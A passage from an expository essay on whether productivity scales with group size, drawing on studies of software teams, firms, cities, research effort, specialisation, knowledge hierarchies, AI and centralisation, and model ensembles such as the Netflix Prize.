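The two sides disagree less about small teams. Maillart and Sornette limit their claim to about 30 to 50 people working at the same time. A later analysis by Gote and colleagues, which built on Scholtes's work, found slight gains from size below 20 contributors and losses above that. According to Gut and Goldman, Murić and colleagues found that output grew superlinearly in projects with fewer than 20 contributors, though less so beyond ten. Productivity in those projects was higher when a few developers did most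 of the work and the others contributed occasionally. A small team may therefore gain from growing if the new members help its core developers instead of sharing the work equally.

### Companies

Companies organize far larger groups than most open-source projects do, and larger companies sell more per employee. *Asymmetric Influence of Employees and Trading Partners on Company's Sales* (2018) states, as a known relation, that sales grow as the number of employees to the power 1.2. At that exponent, a company with ten times the staff sells about 16 times as much. The pattern may not depend on a few unusually successful companies. *Relations between allometric scalings and fluctuations in complex systems* (2012), a study of Japanese firms, uses the same exponent for companies with low, middling and high sales for their size.

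However, sales include more than what employees produce. A supermarket chain's sales, for example, include the price it paid for its groceries. Large companies may also give each worker more machinery, and a driver can move more goods in a bigger lorry with the same skill.

The result reverses when researchers measure a company's size by its assets instead of its people. *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (2021) used data on 31,553 companies listed in the United States from 1950 to 2018 and 3,160 listed in China from 1996 to 2020. In almost every case, sales, costs and net income grew more slowly than assets. The same company can show both patterns. For example, if its staff grows tenfold, its sales 16-fold and its assets 21-fold, its sales per employee rise by 60%, while its sales per dollar of assets fall by about a quarter.

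Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a company with high sales per employee has both the money and a reason to hire more people. The exponent of 1.2 describes how large and small companies differ, so it can't be used to predict what a small company would gain by hiring.

### Cities

Far more people work near one another in a city, but they don't belong to a single organisation. Sornette and colleagues cite studies by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, the first from 2007, that used data from 360 metropolitan areas in the United States. Wages, patents, economic output and crime all grew with population at an exponent of about 1.15, so a city twice as large has about 11% more of each per resident. *Urban Scaling and Effects of Municipal Boundaries* (2022) reports a similar exponent for economic output in the Netherlands, where a city with twice the population is expected to have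 2.22 times the output.

Individual estimates can have wide margins of error. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) reports an exponent of 1.13 for patents in American cities in 2006, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.26. Across that interval, a city with ten times the population would have 10 to 18 times as many patents, and the lower end is barely superlinear.

The exponent also depends on where a city's boundary is drawn. A narrow boundary around a business district can include the output of its offices but exclude many of the people who commute there. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013) redrew city boundaries many times, varying how densely populated an area had to be, and how many of its residents had to commute, to count as part of a city. Total income showed no advantage for larger cities under any of these definitions. Patents grew nonlinearly,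 but their exponent changed with the boundary.

*The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) describes a test of this kind for England and Wales. Most measures there grew in proportion to population, but a few changed from superlinear to sublinear when the boundaries moved. According to the review, this is a serious problem because a theory can be useful if its exponent is slightly wrong, but not if it is unclear whether the exponent is above or below 1. England and Wales might be an exception, and *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017), which compares them with the United States, calls for studies of more countries to find out. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) gives an example from elsewhere in which larger cities appear greener or less green depending on how a city is defined.

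Choosing a curve is also difficult. According to *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, a logarithmic curve fits the American patent data as well as a power law does. The two differ only for places smaller than those in the data, where the logarithmic curve predicts no patents in a town of 200 people and a negative number in a village. This is a good reason to describe the data with a power law, but it doesn't show that the power law is correct.

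Even a reliable exponent would not show whether size makes people more productive. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024) points out that the usual methods do not account for confounding factors or reverse causality. For example, ambitious graduates who would earn more than average anywhere may move to large cities because wages are high there.

### Why a city might scale differently from a firm

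If larger cities do make their residents more productive, one likely reason is that nobody has to coordinate their work. A car maker needs its engine and body designers to agree, and it pays managers to make sure they do. A bakery and a software company on the same street need no such agreement. The number of possible pairs of people grows just as fast in a city as in Brooks's software team, but city residents can seek out the contacts that look useful and ignore everyone else, whereas people on a tightly connected project may have to meet with all the others.

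Measures of a city's output also tend to leave out the drawbacks of living there. High rents, long commutes and crime do not reduce the number of patents. In a company, however, the time employees spend coordinating directly reduces the time they can spend on the product.

Sornette and colleagues suggest another explanation, which treats a city as a collection of separate groups, such as firms and clubs. They assume that each group's output grows with an exponent of 4/3, as in the software projects they studied. If every group were small, a larger city would just contain more of them, and output would grow in proportion to population. If one group contained almost everyone, the city's exponent would also be 4/3. Real cities lie in between. The number of groups larger than size g falls roughly as 1/g^z, and for z between 1 and 4/3 the city's exponent is 4/3 divided by z. A city exponent of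 1.15 requires a z of 1.16.

Sornette and colleagues call this roughly compatible with a published value of about 1.25 for American firms. But 1.25 would give an exponent of only 1.07, which accounts for about half the advantage to be explained. The model also works only if the largest groups keep the exponent of 4/3, but in the same paper's data that effect fades above a few dozen developers. Even if the values don't match, the model does show how a city can have a different exponent from the groups inside it.

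The contrast between cities and firms is less clear than it appears from their exponents. A city's exponent usually relates output to population. Company sales also scale superlinearly with the number of employees, with an exponent of 1.2. The sublinear exponents for companies relate output to assets, and the urban studies did not compare a city's output with the value of its buildings and machines.

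### Researchers and the supply of ideas

Adding researchers might bring less and less new knowledge for two reasons. Researchers who work at the same time may duplicate one another's discoveries, and discoveries may become harder to make once people have found the easy ones. The economist Charles Jones separated these effects in a model of economic growth:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas in the same year. If λ is below 1, they produce less than twice as many because some of their work overlaps, which economists call stepping on toes. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is below 1 and the number of researchers stays constant, the stock of ideas grows by a smaller percentage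 each year.

Estimates of λ vary widely with the method. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling research effort yields 15% more ideas, and increasing it tenfold yields 58% more. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labour or took account of international links, and lower in studies of rich countries only. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, so the average is a rough guide, though it suggests a great deal of crowding.

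The best-known evidence for the second effect is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This figure alone does not show how much harder the ideas had become, because a larger number of researchers also duplicate more of one another's work.

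Given a value for λ, the model can separate the effect of crowding from that of ideas becoming harder to find. Chip density kept growing at about the same rate, so the contribution of the extra researchers, 18^λ, must have just offset the growing difficulty. If λ were 1, ideas would have become 18 times harder to find. If λ were 0.5, they would have become about four times harder to find, and crowding would account for the rest. If λ were 0.2, they would have become only 1.8 times harder to find. Nobody knows λ for chip research in particular, so the same history is compatible with severe depletion of ideas or with severe crowding.

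A lone researcher would also run out of easy ideas in a field, so this effect is no argument against groups. Duplication is mainly a problem for groups, because one person rarely makes the same discovery twice without noticing. Only λ therefore measures a loss from dividing research among many people. Some of that loss may come from rivalry, since competing laboratories often keep their plans secret, and sharing information better could prevent some of the duplication.

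### Does thinking in groups scale sublinearly?

Nobody has measured a general law that group cognition scales sublinearly, with each additional mind adding less than the one before. Some of these results could suggest such a law, but it would be a generalisation from counts of output, many of which have little to do with thinking. Pulling a rope requires almost no thought. Sales depend on prices and machinery as well as ideas, and a count of commits or patents gives a trivial one the same weight as a breakthrough.

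The counts also disagree. Exponents for software teams fall above or below 1 depending on who is counted as a member, and those for companies depend on whether the researcher divides by people or assets. The estimates of λ come closest to supporting the law because they concern new knowledge, but they describe whole industries and economies, where researchers compete as well as cooperate, so they can't show how well a single group thinks together.

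To measure how group cognition scales, an experimenter would have to give groups of many sizes the same problems and measure the quality of their answers and the hours they spent. Hu and colleagues did part of this with 20 tasks, but they compared only individuals, groups of three and groups of six, which is too narrow a range to establish an exponent. The advantage of groups depended strongly on the task, so a single exponent for all group thinking is unlikely.

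The evidence suggests that output per person tends to fall when nobody can see who contributed what, when researchers unknowingly repeat one another's work, or when too many people have to agree before anyone can proceed. All three become more likely as a group grows, but how quickly depends on how its members divide the work and share what they know.

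## How firms combine generalists and specialists

Hardly anyone in a rich country makes a whole product alone, even though working alone requires no coordination. The main reason is that nobody can learn everything the product requires. Learning is slow, working lives are short, and people can't copy their knowledge to a colleague. The share of knowledge that one person can hold also shrinks as the total grows. *As Science Evolves* writes this share as Q/N, where Q is the number of papers a researcher has time to learn and N is the number that exist. Someone who learns 5,000 papers knows 10% of a literature of 50,000, but only 1% once it has grown to 500,000.

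### The burden of knowledge

As discoveries accumulate, inventors have to learn more before they can add anything. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) studied how they cope. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones, who modelled crowding among researchers.) Inventors can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. Ted Hoff, for example, had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip design. Federico Faggin did, and according to an account that Jones quotes, he was probably the only person in the world who did.

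Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technological fields. The probability that an inventor working alone switched fields from one patent to the next fell by about 6% per decade. Among people who first appeared in the data between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Patents don't record ages, so Jones looked up inventors' names and postcodes on a public website of birthdays. He found birth dates for about 56,000 people, who were not a random sample of all inventors.

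These trends could have other causes, such as cheaper telephone calls and travel, which would have made larger teams easier to run. The differences between fields are harder to explain this way. Jones measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and solo inventors in areas with deeper knowledge switched fields less often. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41.

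Inventors' average age at first patent, however, hardly varied with the depth of knowledge in their field. It was 29 in 31 of the 36 fields. Jones attributes this to people choosing their fields. If drug research took ten more years of study than toy design and paid no better over a lifetime, few people would choose it. Inventors therefore study for about equally long in every field, and those in deeper fields learn a smaller share of the knowledge in them.

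Jones did not compare teams' inventions with what their members would have produced separately. For some inventions, that comparison is impossible, because one person would need more than a lifetime to learn what the team knows.

### How far specialisation goes

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that the division of labour is limited mainly by the size of the market. A village, for example, can't keep a heart surgeon busy. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, first published in 1992, argue that coordination costs usually limit specialisation before market size does.

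In their model, all workers start out equally able, and a team must complete many tasks to make the product. In a team of n people, each person does 1/n of the tasks and can spend n times as long on each as someone who does them all. Workers spend part of that time learning the task, which makes every remaining hour more productive. Output on a task therefore grows faster than the time spent on it, in proportion to time^(1 + θ), where θ measures how much learning helps. As a result, output per worker grows as n^θ.

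The coordination cost per worker also rises as the team grows. Members of a large team get a smaller share of what they produce, so they have more reason to shirk. They can demand more money once the others depend on them, and they have more chances to misunderstand one another. A team is the best size when the gain from slightly more specialisation equals the extra coordination cost.

Suppose that the benefit per worker is 10n^0.3 and the coordination cost per worker is 0.5n:

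| Team size | Benefit per worker | Coordination cost per worker | Net output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 16.2 | 2.5 | 13.7 |
| 13 | 21.6 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| 35 | 29.1 | 17.5 | 11.6 |
| 50 | 32.3 | 25.0 | 7.3 |

Each added member raises the benefit per worker by about 3/n^0.7 and the cost by 0.5. The best team size is where the two are equal, at n^0.7 = 6, or about 13 members. If the coordination cost halves to 0.25n, the condition becomes n^0.7 = 12 and the best team has about 35 members. Doubling the benefit to 20n^0.3 has the same effect. Becker and Murphy expect the benefit to increase as knowledge grows, because general knowledge makes it easier to acquire special skills. That would explain why specialisation has spread even where markets were already large.

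With the original costs, a town with ten workers would put them all in one team, so the size of the market would limit specialisation. A city with a thousand workers would have many teams of 13, and people in different teams would have much the same skills. Similarly, most paediatricians in a real city treat the same wide range of childhood illnesses, although each could learn more about a single disease by treating nothing else. If they did, parents would have to visit several specialists to find the right one, because they often don't know what is wrong with their child. Doctors specialise in childhood cancer and liver disease, which take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat.

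Becker and Murphy apply the same reasoning to Smith's own example, a pin factory where each worker performs one step. England had several such factories, which could have merged and divided the work more finely. Perhaps coordinating the workers in a larger factory would have cost more than the finer division of work gained. Becker and Murphy admit that the factories may instead have made pins of different quality or served separate local markets, although pins were cheap to transport.

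The history of medicine fits Becker and Murphy's account of knowledge. Probably no more than 15% of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American doctors by the early 1990s. But they also note that American doctors were much more specialised than those in Canada and Western Europe, who could draw on much the same medical knowledge. Something else must have mattered too, such as how each country paid for care.

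The table compares specialists with generalists given the same total working time. Thirteen specialists in a team produce 15.1 units each, while thirteen generalists working alone produce 9.5 each. But one generalist with thirteen working lives could spend as long on each task as the specialists do and, by the model's formula, would produce about 280 units. The team produces 196 in total, because coordination reduces its output. The generalist would take thirteen times as long to finish, but the specialists' advantage in this model comes entirely from the limits on one person's time. An AI system may not face the same limits.

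### Passing rare problems to experts

Luis Garicano proposed a model in 2000 that divides work by how often each problem occurs, whereas Becker and Murphy divide it by task. In Garicano's model, workers learn to solve common problems and ask an expert about the rest. In a law firm, for example, junior lawyers prepare routine documents and partners handle questions that need more knowledge. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reviews the research that followed.

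This arrangement means that fewer people have to learn to solve rare problems. A worker who meets a problem once in ten years would rarely use the knowledge needed to solve it, but an expert who receives such problems from many workers uses it all the time. It makes sense for workers to learn to solve the common problems, because the expert would otherwise spend all day answering routine questions.

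Suppose each worker gets one problem a day and can solve 90% of them, and each referral takes half a day of an expert's time. Twenty workers would then refer two problems a day, which keeps one expert fully occupied. One expert could serve forty workers if they could solve 95% of problems, but only ten if they could solve 80%.

Whether the hierarchy beats a group of generalists depends on the cost of learning. Suppose each solved problem is worth 1 unit, learning the common problems costs 0.1 units per day over a career, and learning every problem costs 0.4. After subtracting the cost of learning, 21 generalists who each learn everything produce 21 × 0.6 = 12.6 units per day, while 20 workers and one expert produce 20 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 17.6. The hierarchy would lose its advantage only if each referral took three days of the expert's time instead of half a day.

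The calculation assumes that workers always know when a problem is beyond them. A junior lawyer who overlooks a harmful clause in a contract won't ask the partner about it, so the partner's greater knowledge can't prevent the mistake unless the partner also checks the contract.

### When to use a generalist

In a hierarchy like this, the first person to see a problem needs broad knowledge, and an expert needs deep knowledge of cases that any one worker rarely sees. This works well when people can't tell in advance what kind of expert they need. A parent with a sick child can start with an ordinary paediatrician, who treats most cases and refers the others. If the type of problem is obvious, the generalist only adds delay. People with an electrical problem, for example, go straight to an electrician (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013, *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and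 Communication Technology on Firm Organization*).

Generalists can also help specialists work together. WCAI's *Burden of Knowledge Demands New Kind of Innovator* (2015), a radio feature on Jones's research, says that teams of specialists need someone who knows enough to talk to all of them and see the whole project. Sometimes one person can replace two specialists. Becker and Murphy note that many economists who study the law also take law degrees, so they don't have to coordinate with a lawyer. Fewer health economists become doctors, because medical training costs much more.

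Firms are therefore better evidence that generalists benefit from access to specialists than that specialists can do without generalists. In the example with 21 people, twenty handle whatever common problem comes up, and the single expert is valuable only because the others deal with 90% of the problems first.

### Evidence from law firms, French companies and wages

The most direct estimate of what such a hierarchy is worth comes from Garicano and Hubbard's *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, which puts the gain in American lawyers' output at 30% or more. Garicano and Hubbard used data on lawyers' earnings and how their firms were organised to estimate a model, then calculated what the lawyers would have produced without a hierarchy. The figure depends on the model's accuracy because they did not observe the same lawyers with and without a hierarchy.

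The model predicts that the most knowledgeable managers lead larger teams and work with the most knowledgeable workers, who bring them only the hardest problems. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that a 2013 study by Garicano and Hubbard found this pattern in American law firms. They also describe a study of growing French companies, in which wages at each level changed very differently depending on whether the company added a new layer of management. This makes sense if the new managers take over difficult problems, because the people below them then need less knowledge.

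The theory may also explain a change in American pay. From 1986 to the mid-2000s, the gap between high and middle wages widened markedly, while the gap between middle and low wages narrowed slightly. According to the theory, when communication gets easier, top experts can serve more workers, so they earn more. Workers' own knowledge becomes less valuable because they can ask for help, so their wages become more equal. But another theory predicts much the same pattern, and wage data alone aren't enough to choose between them. If computers and workers abroad took over routine jobs, which tended to pay middle wages, demand for middle earners would have fallen without any change in how firms use experts.

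### Employing specialists or hiring them

Becker and Murphy's "team" includes everyone who contributes to a product, even if they work for different firms. A company that supplies doors to General Motors is therefore part of the team that makes the car. This definition leaves open which specialists a firm should employ and which it should pay by the job.

Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree a price and negotiate a contract, then do it all again when something changes. An employer avoids much of this by making one agreement under which an employee follows instructions within certain limits. But managing people becomes harder as a firm grows, so Coase concluded that a firm should take on extra work only if organising it internally costs less than buying it from someone else.

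Whether a landlord employs a specialist or brings one in from outside depends on how often the landlord needs the specialist's skill, which is the same in either case. Many buildings don't have enough electrical work to occupy a full-time electrician, so their owners bring one in when necessary. According to *The Equilibrium Organization of Labor*, very large landlords such as universities usually employ specialists for repairs and minor renovations. For major building projects, landlords of every size tend to contract with an outside firm, because each project is temporary.

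Davis (2003), in *Toward a Unified Transaction Cost Theory of Economic Organization*, models firms and markets as complementing each other in dividing labour, and finds that firms are larger when they trade more with one another. A car maker that can buy good tyres, for example, doesn't need to make them and may be able to expand the part of the business it does best. Coase's argument, by contrast, suggests that firms shrink as markets become easier to use.

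### Who should make the decisions

Even within one firm, a manager may not know enough to direct specialists. Friedrich Hayek described this problem for whole economies in 1945, when he argued against central planning. Much of the knowledge a planner would need is local and changes quickly. A shipper may know which lorries will travel half empty this week, and a shopkeeper may know what surplus stock is available. People often can't put such knowledge into words, let alone send it to a planner in time. Hayek concluded that the people who have this knowledge should make the decisions.

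Prices let specialists coordinate without knowing much about one another. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without hearing about the flood. Becker and Murphy add that people choose what to learn, so a market that rewards rare skills makes better use of existing knowledge and also gives people a reason to acquire more specialised knowledge.

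Companies face a similar problem, since a head office knows less about a branch than the branch's manager does. In Garicano's model, the best place to make a decision depends on the cost of learning enough to make it and the cost of asking someone who already knows. Cheaper information and cheaper communication should therefore have opposite effects on where decisions are made.

In the earlier example, suppose that better communication halves the time each referral takes, to a quarter of a day. One expert can then serve twenty workers even if they solve only 80% of their problems, so the firm can train them less and make more decisions centrally. Suppose instead that better information lets the workers solve 95% of problems rather than 90%. They then make more decisions themselves, and an expert who still spends half a day on each referral can serve forty of them.

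Bloom and colleagues illustrate the difference with two jobs. Ambassadors once had to decide matters of war and peace because instructions from home took too long to arrive, but with fast communication, ministers now make those decisions. Nurses have gained responsibility because better information lets them diagnose many illnesses that once required a doctor.

Bloom and colleagues tested the idea with data from American and European manufacturers:

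| Technology | What it makes cheaper | People whose autonomy it affects | Association with their autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that combines a company's data on orders, stocks and finances (ERP) | Information | Plant managers | Greater |
| Computer-assisted design and manufacturing | Information | Production workers | Greater |
| Internal networks (intranets) | Communication | Plant managers and production workers | Less |

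Autonomy meant that plant managers decided on investment, hiring, new products and sales, and that production workers chose their tasks and pace. The information technologies were also associated with a wider span of control, meaning each manager supervised more people.

A firm that already trusted its plant managers might have been more likely to buy them better software, which would reverse cause and effect. To address this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP supplier started, because nearby firms were more likely to have the software. For intranets, they used differences in communication costs caused by each country's regulation. Both methods strengthened the results. The methods are convincing only if distance and regulation affected autonomy through the technology alone, but few other studies had separated information from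 communication.

### Could AI favour head office?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI would undermine Hayek's case for local decisions in two ways. It could turn local knowledge into data that a head office can store and copy, for example by learning from sales records which ice cream a neighbourhood prefers. It could also process far more of this data than human managers can.

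Their model asks whether a central office or local managers should own assets such as a café's ovens. A café manager who owns the ovens has a strong incentive to learn what local customers like, because she can profit from that knowledge even if she falls out with the chain. A head office that owns them can make the cafés' decisions fit together. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the model says they should own the ovens. If a head office with two managers can hold it too, central ownership is certain to be better when

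λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value she could achieve without the head office. If α is 0.2, the formula guarantees that central ownership is better only when coordination raises the value by more than 60%. Central ownership can still be better below this threshold.

A head office with many branches also has to keep up with all their information. If there are N managers and it can process information from only K of them, the condition becomes

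λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 similar cafés and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed 4.8 to justify central control if the head office can follow 25 cafés, but only 1.2 if it can follow all 100. Better processing therefore makes central control much easier to justify in this example, even if the cafés depend on one another no more than before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not measure λ or α in real firms, so their model shows how AI could favour centralisation, but not how much centralisation to expect.

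Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples of centralisation come from earlier technology. In the 1980s, shops in the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields received instructions from head-office software on when to mix dough, what to bake and when to offer free samples. Walmart connected its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. They also report that American retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. This change shows that large retailers gained customers, but not that they centralised decisions, because a large chain can still let each shop's manager choose what to sell.

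Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several reasons why decisions might stay local. AI systems may have too little data to handle unusual cases well. Messages take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself, however capable the computers on Earth are. Laws may require a human to be responsible, and people may prefer a human judge or doctor even where the law doesn't require one.

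The results from Bloom and colleagues suggest another reason. AI can give a head office more information about its branches, but it can also give branch managers expert advice. A manager who can ask an AI system about cash flow or employment law has less need to ask head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect central control to have the greatest advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another. Decisions are more interdependent in a supermarket chain whose shops share warehouses and suppliers than among repair engineers who each serve their own customers.

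## Ensembles: averaging many models

Unlike a firm, an ensemble gives every member the whole task, so it can gain only when its members' errors cancel out. The members need almost no coordination, but running ten models costs about ten times as much as running one, and the same money might have paid for a single model as accurate as the ensemble.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings with 10% less error than its own program, Cinematch. Contestants received about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. More than 50,000 people took part, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012).

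Netflix measured error by squaring the difference between each prediction and the real rating, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A program that was always wrong by one star would score 1. The company held back 2.8 million ratings and split them at random into two halves. A public leaderboard showed each team's score on one half, the quiz set. Scores on the other half, the test set, decided the prize, and only Netflix knew them. Cinematch's error on the test set was 0.9525, so the target was 0.8572.

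Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* reports an improvement of more than 8.5% in the first 18 months, but the last 1.5 percentage points took about another 16 months.

Teams often improved by merging with their rivals. *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, 2009) describes how, earlier in the contest, the teams in fifth and sixth place combined and jumped to second. Then the leaders' two other serious rivals joined forces and drew level with them. The leaders, a team of three called BellKor, also merged with other teams. They won a $50,000 progress prize in 2007 and won again in 2008 together with a team of two called BigChaos. In 2009 they joined another pair, Pragmatic Theory.

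The seven-member team submitted the winning entry on 26 July 2009. Its error was 0.8554 on the quiz set and 0.8567 on the test set. The test set decided the prize, and the entry's improvement on it was 10.06%. Under Netflix's rules, the earlier entry won a tie. *BellKor Pragmatic Chaos wins Netflix prize by a few minutes* (Ortutay, 2009) describes the team's narrow win over a rival group.

### What the blend added

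*The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) describes the winning entry as a weighted combination of about 820 sets of predictions. Some came from models that describe each customer and each film by a list of numbers and predict a high rating when the two lists match well. Others came from models that predict a rating from the customer's ratings of similar films. Many of the 820 were themselves blends, including one that combined 1,149 small neural networks, each of which received the predictions of three models picked at random.

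Piotte and Chabbert (2009), in *The Pragmatic Theory solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, list the error of each of their own predictors, which makes it possible to compare the blend with its best member. Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, gives the figure for Cinematch:

| Predictions | Error on the quiz set | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | |
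| Winner of the 2007 progress prize, 107 predictors | 0.8712 | 8.4% |
| Best single predictor, 2009 | 0.8713 | 8.4% |
| Winning blend, 2009 | 0.8554 | 10.1% |

The blend beat its best single predictor, so it passed the test of strong synergy. But that predictor alone achieved about five-sixths of the improvement, and the other 800 or so sets of predictions added the rest. The single predictor had also caught up with the 107-predictor blend that won in 2007, so in this contest single models took about two years to match a large ensemble.

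That predictor was a model followed by two steps that corrected its output, so "single" describes it a little loosely. Without the corrections, the model had an error of 0.8760.

Töscher and colleagues also asked how many of the sets the team had needed. They repeatedly removed the least useful one and found that 18 were enough for a 10% improvement on the quiz set. However, 11 of the 18 were blends, some of which drew on hundreds of models, so the result doesn't mean that 18 models could have won the prize.

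A large blend also made it harder to know how good the predictions were. The team used quiz scores to choose a weight for each set of predictions, and with so many weights, some inevitably fit chance patterns in the quiz set. Töscher and colleagues estimated that 800 freely chosen weights would make the quiz error about 0.0007 lower than the error on new ratings. They reduced this difference by about 0.0003 by keeping the weights small. The team beat the target by 0.0009 on the quiz set and by 0.0005 on the test set. Random differences between the two sets could also explain the difference between those margins.

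### Why disagreement helps

In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) gave an exact formula that shows why an ensemble can outperform its members. They called the disagreement among members "ambiguity".

Suppose N models predict a number whose true value is y. Call the prediction of model i fᵢ, and the average of all the predictions m. Each model's error can be split into its distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

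fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(fᵢ − m)(m − y)

Now average this over all the models. The last term disappears, because the distances above the average exactly balance those below it. What remains, after moving one term to the other side, is

(m − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − m)²

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their spread.

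If the truth is 10 and two models predict 8 and 13, their squared errors are 4 and 9, an average of 6.5. The ensemble predicts their mean, 10.5. Each model is 2.5 away from that, so the spread (the average squared distance from the ensemble's prediction) is 6.25. The ensemble's squared error is the average error minus the spread, 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25, which matches the square of its 0.5 distance from the truth.

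Suppose the models predict 12 and 13 instead. Their individual squared errors are again 4 and 9, but the spread is only 0.25, so the ensemble's squared error is 6.25. This ensemble does worse than the model that predicted 12, whereas the first ensemble easily beat both of its members.

Because the spread can't be negative, an average never has a larger squared error than its members have on average. This is true even if the members' errors are closely related, as they usually are. Shared errors limit how much averaging can help, because members that miss on the same side have little spread. The average can still have a larger error than the best member.

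More disagreement does not always make an ensemble more accurate. If the first model had predicted 4 instead of 8, the spread would have risen from 6.25 to 20.25, but the average squared error would have risen more, from 6.5 to 22.5, so the ensemble's squared error would have risen from 0.25 to 2.25.

The spread in the formula depends only on the predictions, so Krogh and Vedelsby could measure it even on cases where they didn't have the right answer. They used it to help estimate how well an ensemble would do on new data.

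### Making members worse to make the blend better

The Netflix winners used this trade-off. Until autumn 2008, Töscher and colleagues had trained each model to be as accurate as possible on its own. They then began to train models one after another, stopping each one when it most improved a blend with all the earlier models. With large ensembles, this usually meant training a model past the point where it was most accurate on its own. This raised the individual models' errors but lowered the error of the blend.

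Training a model for too long makes it over-fit, meaning it learns accidents of its training data along with the real patterns. Koren found over-fitting useful too. The error of one of his neural networks rose from 0.8942 after 62 rounds of training to 0.8952 after 100, and the team put both versions into the blend. Sollich and Krogh, in *Learning with ensembles*, had already solved a simple mathematical model in which large ensembles do best when their members over-fit, because averaging removes much of what each member has learned by accident and so the members can follow the data more closely.

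A company that chose its models by their separate scores would have missed this. An employer who hires by individual results makes the same mistake if the best team does not consist of the best individual performers, as in Hong and Page's simulation. The builder of an ensemble, though, can measure directly how much each candidate adds to the rest, whereas an employer usually has to guess.

### What Netflix put into service

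Netflix never used the full winning blend, according to the company's account quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won*. Netflix had already adopted two algorithms from an earlier stage of the contest, which together had an error of 0.88. Its engineers first had to adapt them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to respond when customers added new ones. Netflix then tested some of the methods in the final solution and decided that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort".

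An error of 0.88 is about 7.5% below Cinematch's, so two algorithms gave Netflix roughly three-quarters of the improvement that the winners achieved with 820 sets of predictions. Piotte and Chabbert agreed that so many models would not be practical in a commercial system, and said the large number was a direct result of a contest that rewarded only accuracy.

Netflix didn't use the winning blend, partly because of the engineering work it required and partly because the company was moving from DVDs to streaming. Streaming let Netflix see what customers actually watched, and predicting star ratings became a smaller part of recommending films. A winning entry that took less work to deploy might also have gone unused.

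### One larger model instead

The contest didn't limit how much computing a team could use, so it didn't compare blends and single models given the same amount of computing. Nobody spent the resources behind all 820 sets of predictions on one model. Koren did, however, make one kind of model much larger. Its error was 0.8777 with a list of 200 numbers for each customer and film, and 0.8762 with 2,000 numbers and the same 40 rounds of training. That is an improvement of 0.0015, and the winning blend's error was about 0.021 lower than the larger model's.

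A likely reason is that there was too little data to make use of the larger model. Customers had rated 200 films on average, but the most common number of ratings was 19, which is too few to estimate 2,000 separate aspects of someone's taste well. Combining different kinds of model, which make different assumptions about the missing information, helped more. Discoveries about the data also helped. For example, Koren found that a simple predictor's error fell from 0.9555 to 0.9278 once it accounted for how many films a customer had rated on the same day.

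Later researchers made more direct comparisons using neural networks. The usual method, a deep ensemble, trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and averages their predictions. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) compared one wide network with several thinner ones that used the same total memory. Splitting the network improved performance once the budget was large enough. This makes sense if widening a network brings diminishing gains, because a very wide network would then lose less than a small one from being made thinner.

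Engineers valued ensembles for more than their accuracy. Disagreement among the members might reveal when a prediction was unreliable, and ensembles seemed to cope better with data unlike their training data. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network could provide both benefits.

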